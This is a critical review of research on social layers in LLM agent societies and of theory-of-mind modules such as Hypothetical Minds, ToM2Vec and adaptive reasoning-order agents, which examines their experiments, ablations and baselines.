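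The regressions include at most 48 agents per version, which suggests that each version was run once. Agents in the same simulation influence each other's opinions, for example through gossip, so they are not independent tests.

In the third test, the researchers examined whether thirty agents would divide up the work of a village. The agents all began with the same personality, community goal and knowledge of where to find the farm, the forest and the minerals. Every five to ten seconds, each agent could set itself a "social goal", such as mining or farming. GPT-4o then assigned each agent a role based on its recent goals. Agents with social awareness settled into different roles, including farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and mostly kept them. Agents without it had roles that were more alike and did not last. The researchers measured the variety of roles with entropy, which is higher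 when agents spread more evenly over more roles. The roles also depended on the community goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only in a village whose goal was to become a military society, while curators and collectors appeared only in an artistic one.

This is the most interesting of the three results because dividing up work is useful in a way that holding an opinion is not. But two features of the prompt that generates social goals could explain it more simply. First, the prompt includes a summary of what everyone else is doing, so an agent can avoid farming merely because the summary already lists several farmers. That takes information about others but no reasoning about their minds, and a fair baseline would receive the same summary. Second, the prompt instructs the agent to keep its current goal unless it has none or has already accomplished it, which may explain some of the persistence.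 One farmer's successive goals, for example, repeat the same sentence almost word for word.

All three tests score text that the agents wrote about others or about their own goals, and the social modules help produce that text. Removing the modules may therefore change what the agents write more than what they know or do. An agent without social awareness might respond to Lila's annoyance in conversation and still write a bland summary of her. Ahn and colleagues don't explain how the agents without social modules produced their summaries, so it's hard to judge how large this effect is.

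Records of actions would avoid the problem, and the role experiment includes some. Artists picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, and guards crafted fences, so the stated roles did correspond to different behaviour. But this analysis covers only agents with social awareness, so we can't tell whether the agents without it also did different jobs while describing their goals in similar words.

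### From feelings to food

The food-sharing test comes closest to measuring whether an agent acts on the feelings it infers in others. A chef had a limited supply of bread, salmon and chicken to give to four hungry characters, whose attitudes to the chef ranged from affection to hostility. Over six runs, the chef gave more food to the characters it thought valued it most.

The outcome here is an action, and the food can be counted. But the experiment has no chef without social awareness for comparison. A chef with only a conversation memory might also favour someone who had just been friendly, since the language model was trained on many stories in which people do that. The hungry characters were also free to act and talk as they liked. Those who liked the chef may have asked more often or more politely, and the chef may have responded to the request rather than to any estimate of how they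 felt.

The published graph also plots the food against the chef's sentiment *towards* each character, which differs from the chef's belief about that character's sentiment. An agent can give food to those it likes without a theory of mind. The result is consistent with the chef inferring characters' feelings from their words and giving food accordingly, but the experiment doesn't isolate the inference.

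The tax experiment has records of behaviour and an ablation, but the ablation is too broad. A law required twenty-five agents to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest whenever taxes were due. Three others campaigned for or against taxation, and a remote agent ran a vote on changing the law. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to 5–10% and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. Pro-tax campaigners pushed payments up. When the researchers kept the law fixed regardless of the vote, payments stayed constant, so the campaigns seem to have worked by changing the law.

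Payments rose after the vote under both kinds of campaigner when the agents had a reduced architecture. This version lacked the social, goal and grounding modules, so its agents may have been poor at judging the campaigners or at turning a written law into the right deposit.

Ahn and colleagues also ran societies of more than 1,000 agents, but the Minecraft server could not keep up, so they analysed a smaller simulation with 500. It included 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers counted agents as direct converts if they used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as indirect converts if they mentioned pasta or spaghetti. Both counts were still rising after two hours. This is a loose definition of conversion, because agents can talk about a religion without belonging to it. There was also only one run and no ablation,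 so the experiment does not show whether the social module helped the religion spread. News had also spread through Smallville, which has no social module.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes most published findings from such simulations as anecdotal because single runs are common. The study used a repeatable simulation of fifty agents that have lasting memories and choose whether, with whom and how to communicate. Giving one agent another's accumulated memories moved its behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, averaged over twenty pairs. Swapping persona descriptions had a slightly smaller effect. Ordinary memory thus explains much of the difference in behaviour between agents, and a separate social record has to add something beyond that.

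### Storing an agent's own emotions

Two designs from 2026 store different kinds of social information, and both were tested on several language models. In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each agent a lasting emotional state. This is meant to remedy what they call emotional amnesia, where two characters argue, part, and meet again an hour later as if nothing had happened.

The state consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, for pleasure, arousal (how energized the agent is) and dominance (how much in control it feels). A fast update changes them after every exchange in a conversation. A slower one follows reflection. Between updates, the state fades towards zero:

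s(t + Δt) = s(t) · 2^(−Δt/T)

T is the half-life, which Fu and colleagues set to 120 minutes. In one conversation, the shopkeeper Tom complains to the pharmacist John about Sam Moore, who may run for mayor. Tom's pleasure rises from 0.22 to 0.72 as John comes to agree with him, while John's falls from 0.22 to −0.07. If nothing else happened, Tom's pleasure would fall to 0.36 after two hours.

Language models don't handle such coordinates well as instructions, so the software translates them into words. It finds the three closest points among 264,705 speech segments that people have labelled with emotions. The language model then combines those labels with the agent's personality and memories into a short description of how the agent feels, which goes into later prompts. The software also tags new memories with the agent's current emotion.

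Strictly speaking, Tom's emotional state belongs to the individual layer, because he has only one, not a separate one for each acquaintance, and it describes him rather than John. His feelings about a particular person persist only through the tagged memories. Even so, the stored state could greatly change his social behaviour.

Fu and colleagues simulated twelve hours in the lives of 25 agents and had three language models judge the results. They compared three of their six agent models with a baseline built like Smallville:

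| Agent model | Change in believability | Change in empathy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +35% to +85% | +22% to +34% |
| Grok | +25% to +61% | −8% to −4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −26% to −7% | +18% to +26% |

The ranges cover the three judges. Emotional continuity, the coherence of an agent's emotions over time, improved most. For GPT-5.2, one judge's score rose from 2.1 to 6.7 out of 10. Human annotators who scored a subset agreed closely with one of the judges.

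The smallest model became less believable although its continuity improved. Fu and colleagues suspect that it treats an emotional description as an instruction to show the emotion, and so exaggerates it. They also suggest that Grok attends so much to its own state that it misses its partner's. Both explanations are guesses, but a record that helps one language model can harm another, so the same architecture may pass or fail an ablation depending on the model.

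The ablations cover only one model, Kimi K2, with one judge. The caption of the results table defines its plus and minus signs inconsistently, so the figures here follow Fu and colleagues' interpretation in the text. Cutting the link from emotion to memory and generated text lowered continuity by 1.72 points, and replacing the verbal description with raw coordinates lowered it by 1.94. Removing fading lowered believability by 1.22. Empathy was 0.28 to 0.50 points higher in every reduced version than in the full system, so on this model, at least, remembering its own feelings did not make an agent better at responding to someone else's.

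The agents' relationships were also highly reciprocal, meaning that when two agents had ties to each other, those ties were usually similar in strength. Fu and colleagues treat this as a benefit of stored emotion, but they report no network figures for the baseline. Both agents rate their relationship after the same conversation, so similar ratings might appear without an emotional state.

### Storing trust in every other agent

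CAREB-MAS, which Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, keeps a separate entry for each partner. They built it to study a theory of the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong, who described rural society as circles of obligation that surround each person and weaken with distance. The simulation runs for 30 rounds with 18 agents: two families of six, and six agents without relatives. In each round, the agents form communities, give speeches, propose how to divide the labour, and produce and share three kinds of goods.

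After each round, three parts update what an agent thinks of the others:

- The **Empathy Core** rates every action the agent observed on five scales, such as how much it helped or harmed the agent.
- The **Ethical Resonator** combines these ratings into a moral judgment of each other agent, which can be approving, condemning or corrective.
- The **Social Identity Matrix** stores a level of trust and closeness from 1 to 5 for each other agent.

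A final module turns all this into beliefs, desires and intentions for the next round. This belief-desire-intention (BDI) scheme is an older way of organizing software agents, and Ji and colleagues use it alone as their baseline. The BDI-only agents still call a language model and have information about the history, their skills and who belongs to which family, but they lack the three social parts.

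The comparison below uses families with equal starting skills. Ji and colleagues ran it on three models, but the table omits GPT-4o-mini because its main figures are identical to DeepSeek-V3's to the last digit, which is implausible for two different models.

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3, full | DeepSeek-V3, BDI only | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, full | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, BDI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
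| Division of labour | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Proposals to the other family | 6.9% | 0.7% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Authority over others | 0.186 | 0.056 | 0.382 | 0.234 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that stable specialization comes largely from the language models themselves. That would contrast with *Project Sid*, where roles disappeared without the social modules. But their specialization score is the cosine similarity between an agent's skills and its preferences or output, so it is high whenever the two have the same proportions, whether or not the agent specializes. An agent that is equally skilled at producing all three goods and wants them in equal amounts would score a perfect 1.

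The other two rows are more informative because Ji and colleagues computed them from logged proposals and decisions, not from an agent's description of its neighbours. Without the social parts, agents almost stopped making proposals to the other family. Their authority, which measures how closely others' final choices match an agent's proposals to them, also fell. For DeepSeek-V3, some of that fall follows from the definition, because an agent that makes no proposals to others has an authority of zero, and the share of proposals that agents addressed to themselves rose from 56% to 86%. Gemini's agents still directed 62% of their proposals at others, down from 66%, but their authority fell by 39%. Their proposals seem to have become less persuasive or less well suited to the recipients.

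It is harder to say which social part was responsible. The matrix does more than inform an agent's reasoning, because ordinary code uses it to decide who belongs to the same community. Two agents are linked with probability

0.1 · (s̄ − 1) + ε

where s̄ is the average of their ratings of each other and ε is a random number between 0 and 0.3. Two agents who rate each other 5 have on average a 55% chance of a link, compared with 15% for two who rate each other 1. A clustering algorithm then sorts the linked agents into communities, and agents make their proposals within them. Deleting the matrix may therefore change whom the agents can address as well as what they think of them. Some of the family pattern was also there from the start, since the designers set the initial ratings and a minimum level of closeness between relatives.

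Removing one judging part at a time had a much smaller effect than switching to the BDI-only version. With DeepSeek-V3, the number of proposals to the other family fell from 59 to 45 without the Empathy Core, to 55 without the Ethical Resonator, and to 1 in the BDI-only version. Authority fell slightly without the Empathy Core and rose to 0.252 without the Ethical Resonator. Ji and colleagues infer that the two parts can partly replace each other. But it may be that neither matters much, and that proposals collapsed in the BDI-only version because it also lacked the matrix and the communities built on it. Telling these explanations apart would require removing both judging parts while keeping the matrix, which Ji and colleagues did not test.

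## Guessing another agent's strategy and testing the guess

Agents in CAREB-MAS revise their trust ratings every round, but the system never checks whether a rating predicts what the other agent does next. Hypothetical Minds, by Cross and colleagues, builds its social layer around such a check. Its agent guesses another agent's strategy, uses the guess to predict what that agent will do, and relies on the guess as long as the predictions come true.

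### From a duel to a plan

Cross and colleagues developed the agent mainly on Running With Scissors, a game that spreads rock-paper-scissors over a map. Two players walk around and collect pieces that stand for rock (R), paper (P) and scissors (S). When one player zaps the other, the game compares their inventories. If v gives the shares of the three pieces in a player's inventory and w those in the opponent's, the player receives

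r = 10 · [v_R(w_S − w_P) + v_P(w_R − w_S) + v_S(w_P − w_R)]

and the opponent receives −r. A player with five papers, one rock and one scissors who meets an opponent with five scissors, one rock and one paper gets −3.27. Players never see each other's inventories, so the loser has to infer from the −3.27 that the opponent held mostly scissors.

The individual layer extends the design of Smallville's characters. Software describes the visible part of the map in text, and a memory stores where the agent last saw each object, along with its past inventories and rewards. A subgoal module turns a plan into steps such as walking to a coordinate, and ordinary pathfinding code carries them out. The theory-of-mind module sits between memory and subgoals, and runs after every duel:

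1. The language model estimates what the opponent held from the agent's own inventory and reward.
2. The software compares this with the predictions from before the duel and updates the score of each hypothesis.
3. The model writes a new hypothesis, for example that the opponent always plays scissors. The prompt contains the history of duels and the best earlier hypotheses, so the model can refine one of them or repeat it.
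4. The model predicts the opponent's next move from the newest hypothesis, and separately from each of the k best earlier ones (k is 5 by default).
5. In the same call as each prediction, the model picks the inventory that would beat the predicted move.

The agent chooses a plan based on h*, its best hypothesis about its partner. The plan is z = LLM(M, h*), where M is the memory, and the steps are g = LLM(O, M, z), where O is the current observation. The hypothesis therefore influences the steps only through the plan.

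The estimate and the new hypothesis take one model call each, and the predictions take k + 1, for a total of 3 + k. Once a hypothesis scores above a threshold, the software treats it as validated, skips step 3 and uses only that hypothesis in step 4, which leaves two calls. If no hypothesis has passed the threshold, the software bases its plan on the newest one.

### How a hypothesis earns its score

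Cross and colleagues describe the module as an approximation of Bayesian inference in plain language. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after the agent has seen behaviour τ:

p(h | τ) ∝ p(τ | h) · p(h)

The best hypothesis h is the one with the highest product of likelihood and prior. The score stands in for the likelihood p(τ | h), which measures how well h accounts for the behaviour τ. The prior p(h), which is how plausible h was beforehand, isn't represented by a number. It consists of the language model's tendency to suggest some hypotheses over others, plus the influence of the best earlier guesses it receives as input.

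The score V of a hypothesis starts at 0 and changes after each prediction:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and the learning rate α is 0.3. The rule comes from psychological models of learning by trial and error. Suppose that Agent A's hypothesis is that Agent B always starts with the pans:

| Evening | Agent B starts with | r | New value of V |
|---|---|---|---|
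| 1 | Pans | +1 | 0 + 0.3(1 − 0) = 0.300 |
| 2 | Pans | +1 | 0.300 + 0.3(1 − 0.300) = 0.510 |
| 3 | Pans | +1 | 0.510 + 0.3(1 − 0.510) = 0.657 |
| 4 | Pans | +1 | 0.657 + 0.3(1 − 0.657) = 0.760 |
| 5 | Plates | −1 | 0.760 + 0.3(−1 − 0.760) = 0.232 |

The threshold is 0.7, so the hypothesis passes on the fourth evening and fails on the fifth. It then needs three more correct predictions to pass again.

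The test is strict because a wrong prediction turns V into 0.7V − 0.3, which is at most 0.4, so even a hypothesis with a perfect record loses its status after one miss. A follow-up, *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025), equates the threshold with about 85% accuracy. That is right on average, because a hypothesis with accuracy p has an average score of 2p − 1, but its score still drops below the threshold after every miss. Discounting past results this quickly is useful when an opponent changes strategy, but wasteful when a partner is only a little unpredictable, as most people are.

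A fully Bayesian version would keep all the evidence and weigh the hypotheses against each other. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, do this with a method called ROTE. A language model writes many short Python programs that could explain an agent's behaviour. Each program gives probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides ε among the others. For each program, ROTE multiplies the probabilities of the agent's actual actions over the whole history and weights the result by a prior. It then predicts the next action from a weighted mix of the best programs. A wrong prediction lowers a program's weight, but its earlier correct predictions still count. Jha and colleagues report up to 50% better prediction accuracy than rival methods, but they did not test whether an agent acts better because of these predictions. *SOM* (2026) instead proposes a causal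 model that links what an opponent can observe to its decisions.

### Thirty scenarios

Cross and colleagues ran Hypothetical Minds on GPT-4 in four environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games with ready-made partners and opponents. The environments were the two-player game, an eight-player version of it, a cooking game in a divided kitchen, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent played five episodes in each of 30 scenarios, which had different partners or populations. The prompts did not reveal the other players' strategies.

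Three of the baselines, ReAct, Reflexion and PlanReAct, also used a language model. PlanReAct writes a high-level plan before choosing its steps, and is the baseline most similar to Hypothetical Minds without the theory-of-mind module. The other two baselines, PPO and OPRE, learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error over a very large number of games. The table averages the published rewards over the scenarios of each environment.

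| Environment (scenarios) | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | ReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, two players (9) | 44.9 | 12.8 | 16.7 | 8.2 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Running With Scissors, eight players (8) | 14.3 | −2.2 | 2.7 | −1.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cooking (3) | 518.0 | 383.7 | 364.5 | 287.8 | 110.0 | 40.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (10) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 16.4 | 48.8 |

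Hypothetical Minds was the best language-model agent in 23 scenarios and the best of all six agents in 20. In the two-player game, its rewards stayed around zero or below while it gathered information. They began to rise once it had written a good hypothesis, and stayed high after it had validated that hypothesis.

Most of the advantage in that game came against opponents whose strategies are easy to test this way. In four of the nine scenarios, the opponent plays the same move throughout, and Hypothetical Minds beat PlanReAct by 35 to 49 points. In three more, the opponent plays or settles on a single move in most episodes. Only one scenario has an opponent in every episode that counters the agent's previous move. In that scenario, Hypothetical Minds earned 23.2 and PlanReAct 21.1, with standard errors of about 5, so the module made no measurable difference against the most responsive opponent.

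A correct hypothesis about the partner can be of little use in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is the best reply both to a partner who always cooperates and to one who always defects, so a player doesn't need to know which it faces. Hypothetical Minds was the weakest of the four language-model agents against a constant defector and against a partner that cooperates at first and then defects. It did better where the right reply depends on the partner's rule. With a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the agent's previous choice, it scored 52.5 to PlanReAct's 42.2. OPRE still led in eight of the ten scenarios. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collects pieces more efficiently, since their own agent often crossed the map for pieces it could have found nearby.

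In the eight-player game, the agent keeps a separate set of hypotheses for each opponent and chooses whom to fight. It scored lower than a baseline in two scenarios. In one of them, where most opponents play scissors but some switch to paper, it averaged −2.6 while Reflexion averaged 10.6. One very bad episode accounts for much of that gap, and five episodes are too few to make the comparison conclusive.

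For the cooking game, Cross and colleagues also gave Hypothetical Minds a self-reflection step like Reflexion's, in which the agent works out why an action failed. PlanReAct had no such step, and the baselines tended to get stuck trying to add tomatoes to a full pot. Reflexion is therefore the better comparison, although it lacks a high-level plan. Hypothetical Minds scored 628 with a skilled partner, compared with 293 for Reflexion. With a partner that never moved, the scores were 427 and 398, a difference within the margin of error. A larger gap with the skilled partner is what one would expect if modelling the partner helped, because an idle partner has no strategy to model.

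### Which part of the module matters

The ablations in the original work compare five versions of the module in the two-player game. Using one call for all the reasoning did worse than using separate calls for the hypothesis and the plan. Adding the scores improved the results, and the agent then earned more than 10 points in every scenario, whether or not it also refined old hypotheses. Refining them helped most against the opponent that counters the previous move.

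A further version kept scoring and refinement but dropped the prompts about the opponent's strategy. It did well against adaptive opponents and badly against fixed ones. Cross and colleagues conclude that explicit theory of mind is crucial for recognizing a fixed strategy. But this version also scored its hypotheses by reward instead of by prediction, and it lacked a useful hint. The normal prompt includes the possibility that the opponent plays "the same pure policy every time" and explains how to exploit that, so an agent that gets it has less to discover.

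The 2025 follow-up used plain rock-paper-scissors, without a map, and seven bots that each followed a rule 90% of the time for 300 rounds. Four of the bots had simple rules, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. Running on GPT-4o, Hypothetical Minds won 74–77% of rounds against three of these four, where chance is 33%. ReAct, here the same agent without the module, won 14–50% against the simple bots.

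The team also compared each version with 218 people who had played the same bots. Over a game, the full agent's win rate rose and fell roughly as people's did, with a correlation of 0.38. Without scoring, the correlation was −0.23. That version had no record of which ideas had worked, so it had to come up with the right one again every round.

The fourth simple bot copied the player's last move. People worked this out easily, but the agent did worse than chance, often because it concluded that the bot was trying to *beat* the agent's last move. Of the GPT-4o versions, only the one without any written reasoning beat chance. The full agent did well when it used Llama 3 as its language model, so the failure seems to come from the guesses GPT-4o tends to make.

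Two further tests support that explanation. When the researchers gave the agent the bot's true rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. It did almost as well when it chose from a list of all seven rules. Its scoring and planning were therefore good enough, and it failed mostly because it never thought of the right rule. A hint to watch how the bot changes its move after a win, loss or tie raised the agent's win rates against two harder bots from near chance to 67% and 72%. Since hints can have such large effects, the advice in the original prompt may have affected the results more than it seemed to.

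### Was it the extra computation?

Cross and colleagues gave every baseline less computation than their own agent, Hypothetical Minds. An episode of the two-player game cost about $10 with Hypothetical Minds, $8 with Reflexion, $6 with ReAct and $4 with PlanReAct. *PACE* counts a gain only if the baseline used at least as many tokens, and by that rule the agent's advantage over these baselines is unproven. Cross and colleagues report that the most expensive episodes earned lower rewards, but this doesn't rule out that the extra computation helped. The agent makes fewer calls once it has validated a guess about its opponent, so a predictable opponent makes an episode both cheaper and more successful.

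The evidence on the scoring step alone is better. When the agent keeps no old hypotheses (k = 0), each use of the module takes three calls. When it keeps one (k = 1), each use takes four calls until a hypothesis is validated and two afterwards, so keeping one may need fewer calls against a predictable opponent. In the rock-paper-scissors study, Cross and colleagues found that performance rose sharply from k = 0 to k = 1 but hardly at all from k = 1 to k = 9. Making the model's suggestions more varied lowered the win rate against all five bots that the agent had been beating. The benefit of scoring therefore probably comes from remembering which guesses worked rather than from extra computation.

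Agent A could get the same benefit from scoring hypotheses about when the dishwasher jams, so the benefit is not specific to reasoning about minds. Most of the useful hypotheses in these games describe a pattern of moves, not what the opponent believes or wants, and the prompt for rock-paper-scissors includes the reminder that "you are just playing an algorithm". Unlike recursive designs, the module also leaves out the opponent's reasoning about the agent.

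The language models are old as well. GPT-4 without the module earned little against an opponent that always played rock, which a current model should beat easily. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fits programs to the moves of people and language models in rock-paper-scissors. The programs for Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 track how an opponent's choice depends on earlier moves, while the program for people does not. In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker-playing agents developed detailed models of their opponents only when they had persistent memory. Memory and a strong model may therefore already provide much of what the module added to GPT-4.

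Explicit reasoning steps can still help a newer model. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had GPT-5.4 play 50-round matches of a hide-and-seek game against an algorithm that models how the other player learns. In one condition, the model had to state the opponent's strategy, its likely next move and the best reply before choosing its own move. As the hider, it earned 9.0 points more per match than when it only gave its move. As the seeker, it earned 1.7 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. The same steps made an older model play much worse against a simpler opponent.

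### Learned vectors instead of written guesses

Hypothetical Minds can hold several hypotheses, but it acts on only one. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOM2VEC* that using language encourages this, because a sentence about a partner's intentions tends to commit to a single possibility. Their method, ToM2Vec, replaces the sentence with ten vectors, which are long lists of numbers inside the language model. Each vector can in principle represent several possibilities at once.

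Training uses two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which play together. At each step, the partner writes out its reasoning. The software keeps the network's internal state at the first and last words of that text and at the middle of eight sections in between, which gives ten target vectors z₁, …, z₁₀. The other copy sees only its own side of the game and has to produce ten vectors ẑ₁, …, ẑ₁₀ that match them. It does so one at a time and feeds each vector back into the network as the next input, without turning it into a word. Training minimizes

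L = 1 − (1/10) Σ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ)

where cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The reward from the game plays no part. After training, the agent no longer needs access to its partner's reasoning. It produces the ten vectors from its own context, then reasons and acts with them as part of its input.

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested the method in several games. The clearest gains came in Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They played 30 games on each of three layouts:

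| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 |
| Prompt to think about the partner | 96.4 |
| Training to write the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Majority vote over three lines of reasoning | 98.7 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Partner's actual intention and next action supplied | 117.7 |

This comparison controls for computation better than the tests of Hypothetical Minds do. The vectors add about 10% to the time per decision, while the majority vote samples three full lines of reasoning and gains only 4 points. The baseline trained in words also gets practice in the game. ToM2Vec recovers about half of what an agent would gain from knowing its partner's intention and next action.

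It is less certain that the vectors represent the *partner*. During training the partner is a copy of the agent, so the agent could often be right by working out what it would think in the partner's place. This egocentric projection would fail with a partner who thinks differently. Tests with other partners make this less of a worry. With GPT-5.4 as the partner, ToM2Vec scored 17 points more on average than the untrained model, and with Gemma 4 it scored 8 more. When asked about its partner, the trained agent also identified the partner's current subtask 62% of the time, up from 53%, and the partner's belief about the agent's aim 52% of the time, up from 42%. Training an agent to predict its *own* later reasoning in the same way would show how much of the gain depends on the partner, but Sivakumaran and colleagues did not run this test.

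Results elsewhere are weaker. In a negotiation among six parties, the share of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%, compared with 68% for a prompt to think about the partner. None of the differences in deal success was significant in the paper's own tests, although Sivakumaran and colleagues call the result significantly better than every baseline. In the card game Hanabi, ToM2Vec scored 11.3 out of 25, compared with 8.9 for the untrained model and 10.6 for training in words. Only the improvement over the untrained model was significant. On a version of the Maxi test set in a kitchen, ToM2Vec answered 88% of the questions correctly, as did the majority vote.

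ToM2Vec and Hypothetical Minds have not been tested in the same game, and they solve somewhat different problems. Hypothetical Minds starts with no knowledge of a particular opponent and tests its guesses over many encounters. ToM2Vec learns in advance how partners tend to reason and applies that to the current situation, but it has no score to show when a prediction is wrong. A person can also read a hypothesis written by Hypothetical Minds and see that it is wrong, as with the bot that copied moves, but can learn what ToM2Vec's ten vectors represent only through indirect tests.

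## How many levels deep agents reason about each other

Hypothetical Minds predicts what an opponent will do, but not what the opponent expects the agent to do. This becomes a problem once both agents have a social layer. If Agent A expects Agent B to load the dishwasher, Agent A goes to the sink. If Agent B expects Agent A to load it, both go to the sink and nobody loads the dishwasher.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to how many levels deep each agent reasons about the other, called its theory-of-mind order.

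### Three orders and a simple game

An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. In state s, it picks the action with the highest value Q, which is the total reward the agents can expect:

π⁽⁰⁾(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

An order-1 agent assumes that its partner has order 0, predicts the partner's action on that basis, and picks the best reply. An order-2 agent assumes that its partner has order 1. For any order k above 0, agent i forms a prediction b about its partner j and replies to it:

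bᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = πⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(s)

πᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, bᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾, a)

A language model makes each prediction and each choice from a description in words. The formulas define what the model should approximate, but the software never calculates Q. Mu and colleagues stop at order 2 because people rarely seem to reason further than that.

In the simplest game, two agents choose A or B at the same time without talking. Each earns 5 points if the choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose an order-0 agent picks A. An order-1 agent expects its partner to pick A, so it picks B. Two order-0 agents therefore both pick A, two order-1 agents both pick B, and neither pair scores. When an order-0 agent plays with an order-1 agent, their choices differ and each earns 5 points.

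An order-2 agent expects B and picks A, just like an order-0 agent. With two options, an agent's choice depends only on whether its order is odd or even. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out the same overlap in a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure depth of reasoning.

The experiment had 15 rounds, and each agent could see its partner's previous choice. Mu and colleagues started every run from a failed round so that no pair could succeed through a lucky start. If both agents have just picked A, an order-0 agent assumes its partner will pick A again, so it switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. Two order-0 agents therefore keep switching at the same time and two order-1 agents both keep picking A, so neither pair succeeds.

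### Results for fixed orders

Mu and colleagues also tested the agents on two grids, where each agent has to reach its own goal without blocking the other, and on a symmetric Overcooked kitchen, where they have to deliver an onion soup. All agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, with 30 runs per pairing. The ranges below cover the different pairings, and failed runs count as the maximum number of steps.

| Task and measure | Orders differ by one | Equal orders, or 0 with 2 |
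|---|---|---|
| Choice game, partner's last choice visible (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
| Choice game, partner's past totals visible (points out of 75) | 75 | 0–22 |
| Wider grid (steps, at most 30) | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Narrower grid (steps, at most 30) | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Overcooked (steps, at most 100) | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 |

A social layer can therefore leave a pair no better off if both agents have the same one. In the first game, two order-0 agents score 0 and so do two order-1 agents, but a pair with one of each scores 75. An ablation that removed the layer from both order-1 agents would suggest that it does nothing, even though removing it from the mixed pair would lower the score from 75 to 0.

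Extra computation cannot explain this pattern. Each additional order adds a simulated decision, so two order-2 agents compute more than an order-0 agent and an order-1 agent combined, yet they still fail.

The pattern is much weaker when several replies would work. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and raised the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random. Pairs of equal order scored 35 to 59 points. Pairs of order 0 and order 2 scored 55 to 66, often more than pairs of order 1 and order 2 (47 to 70), which in theory should score higher. Mu and colleagues made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

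### An agent that estimates its partner's order

Mu and colleagues' remedy is an adaptive agent that works out its partner's order during play. It simulates partners of orders 0, 1 and 2 and treats each as an expert that predicts the real partner's next action. It chooses one prediction, acts in response to it, and then checks all three predictions against what the partner did.

They tried two standard algorithms for choosing an expert. Follow-the-Leader uses the expert with the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge gives every expert a weight of 1, multiplies the weight by e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 after each mistake, and picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight. If the order-1 expert has been wrong twice and the other two have made no mistakes, the weights for orders 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.14 and 1, so Hedge picks them with probabilities of 47%, 6% and 47%. Orders 0 and 2 make the same prediction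 in the two-option game, so the agent would be right 94% of the time.

The table averages over the two player positions.

| Partner | Choice game, points: Leader / Hedge | Narrower grid, steps: Leader / Hedge | Overcooked, steps: Leader / Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 / 73 | 7.3 / 8.7 | 44 / 47 |
| Order 1 | 70 / 70 | 9.9 / 10.0 | 52 / 55 |
| Order 2 | 75 / 73 | 7.9 / 8.8 | 46 / 47 |
| Another adaptive agent | 0 / 68 | 27.2 / 8.6 | 51 / 51 |

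With fixed partners, both versions do almost as well as an agent of the right order. Follow-the-Leader's rule explains its scores in the choice game if it breaks ties in favour of order 0. Its first guess is then right for partners of order 0 or 2, and it loses one round with a partner of order 1. Two Follow-the-Leader agents make the same wrong guess about each other, record the same mistake and change their guesses together in every round. Hedge avoids this because it picks at random, so the two agents soon differ.

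Leaving the record of mistakes to ordinary code makes sense because language models are better at reasoning to a given depth than at working out which depth they need. Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on games that called for up to ten levels of reasoning. When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one level short. In the two-option game, an error of one level would always lead to the wrong action.

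When the models had to infer the opponent's reasoning level from 30 of its past moves, accuracy stayed above 80% in one game but fell to 10–18% in another and below 3% in a third. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, play at a level that depends on the type of game and does not change over the rounds.

### Understanding a partner or merely differing from it

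The adaptive agent's scores look less impressive beside a simple rule with no partner model. Under this rule, an agent picks A or B at random until the two agents' choices differ, then repeats its last choice. Two agents that follow the rule have an even chance of success in each round until they first succeed, so they lose about one round on average and score about 70 points. The rule would also average about 70 with any of the fixed-order agents. Mu and colleagues did not test this baseline. Random choices might do worse in the grids or in Overcooked, where a wrong move can block both agents.

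The Overcooked experiments did include a comparison agent trained by reinforcement learning, with no explicit theory of mind. Averaged over various partners, that agent needed 49.1 steps. The two adaptive versions of the paper's own agent needed 48.1 and 49.2.

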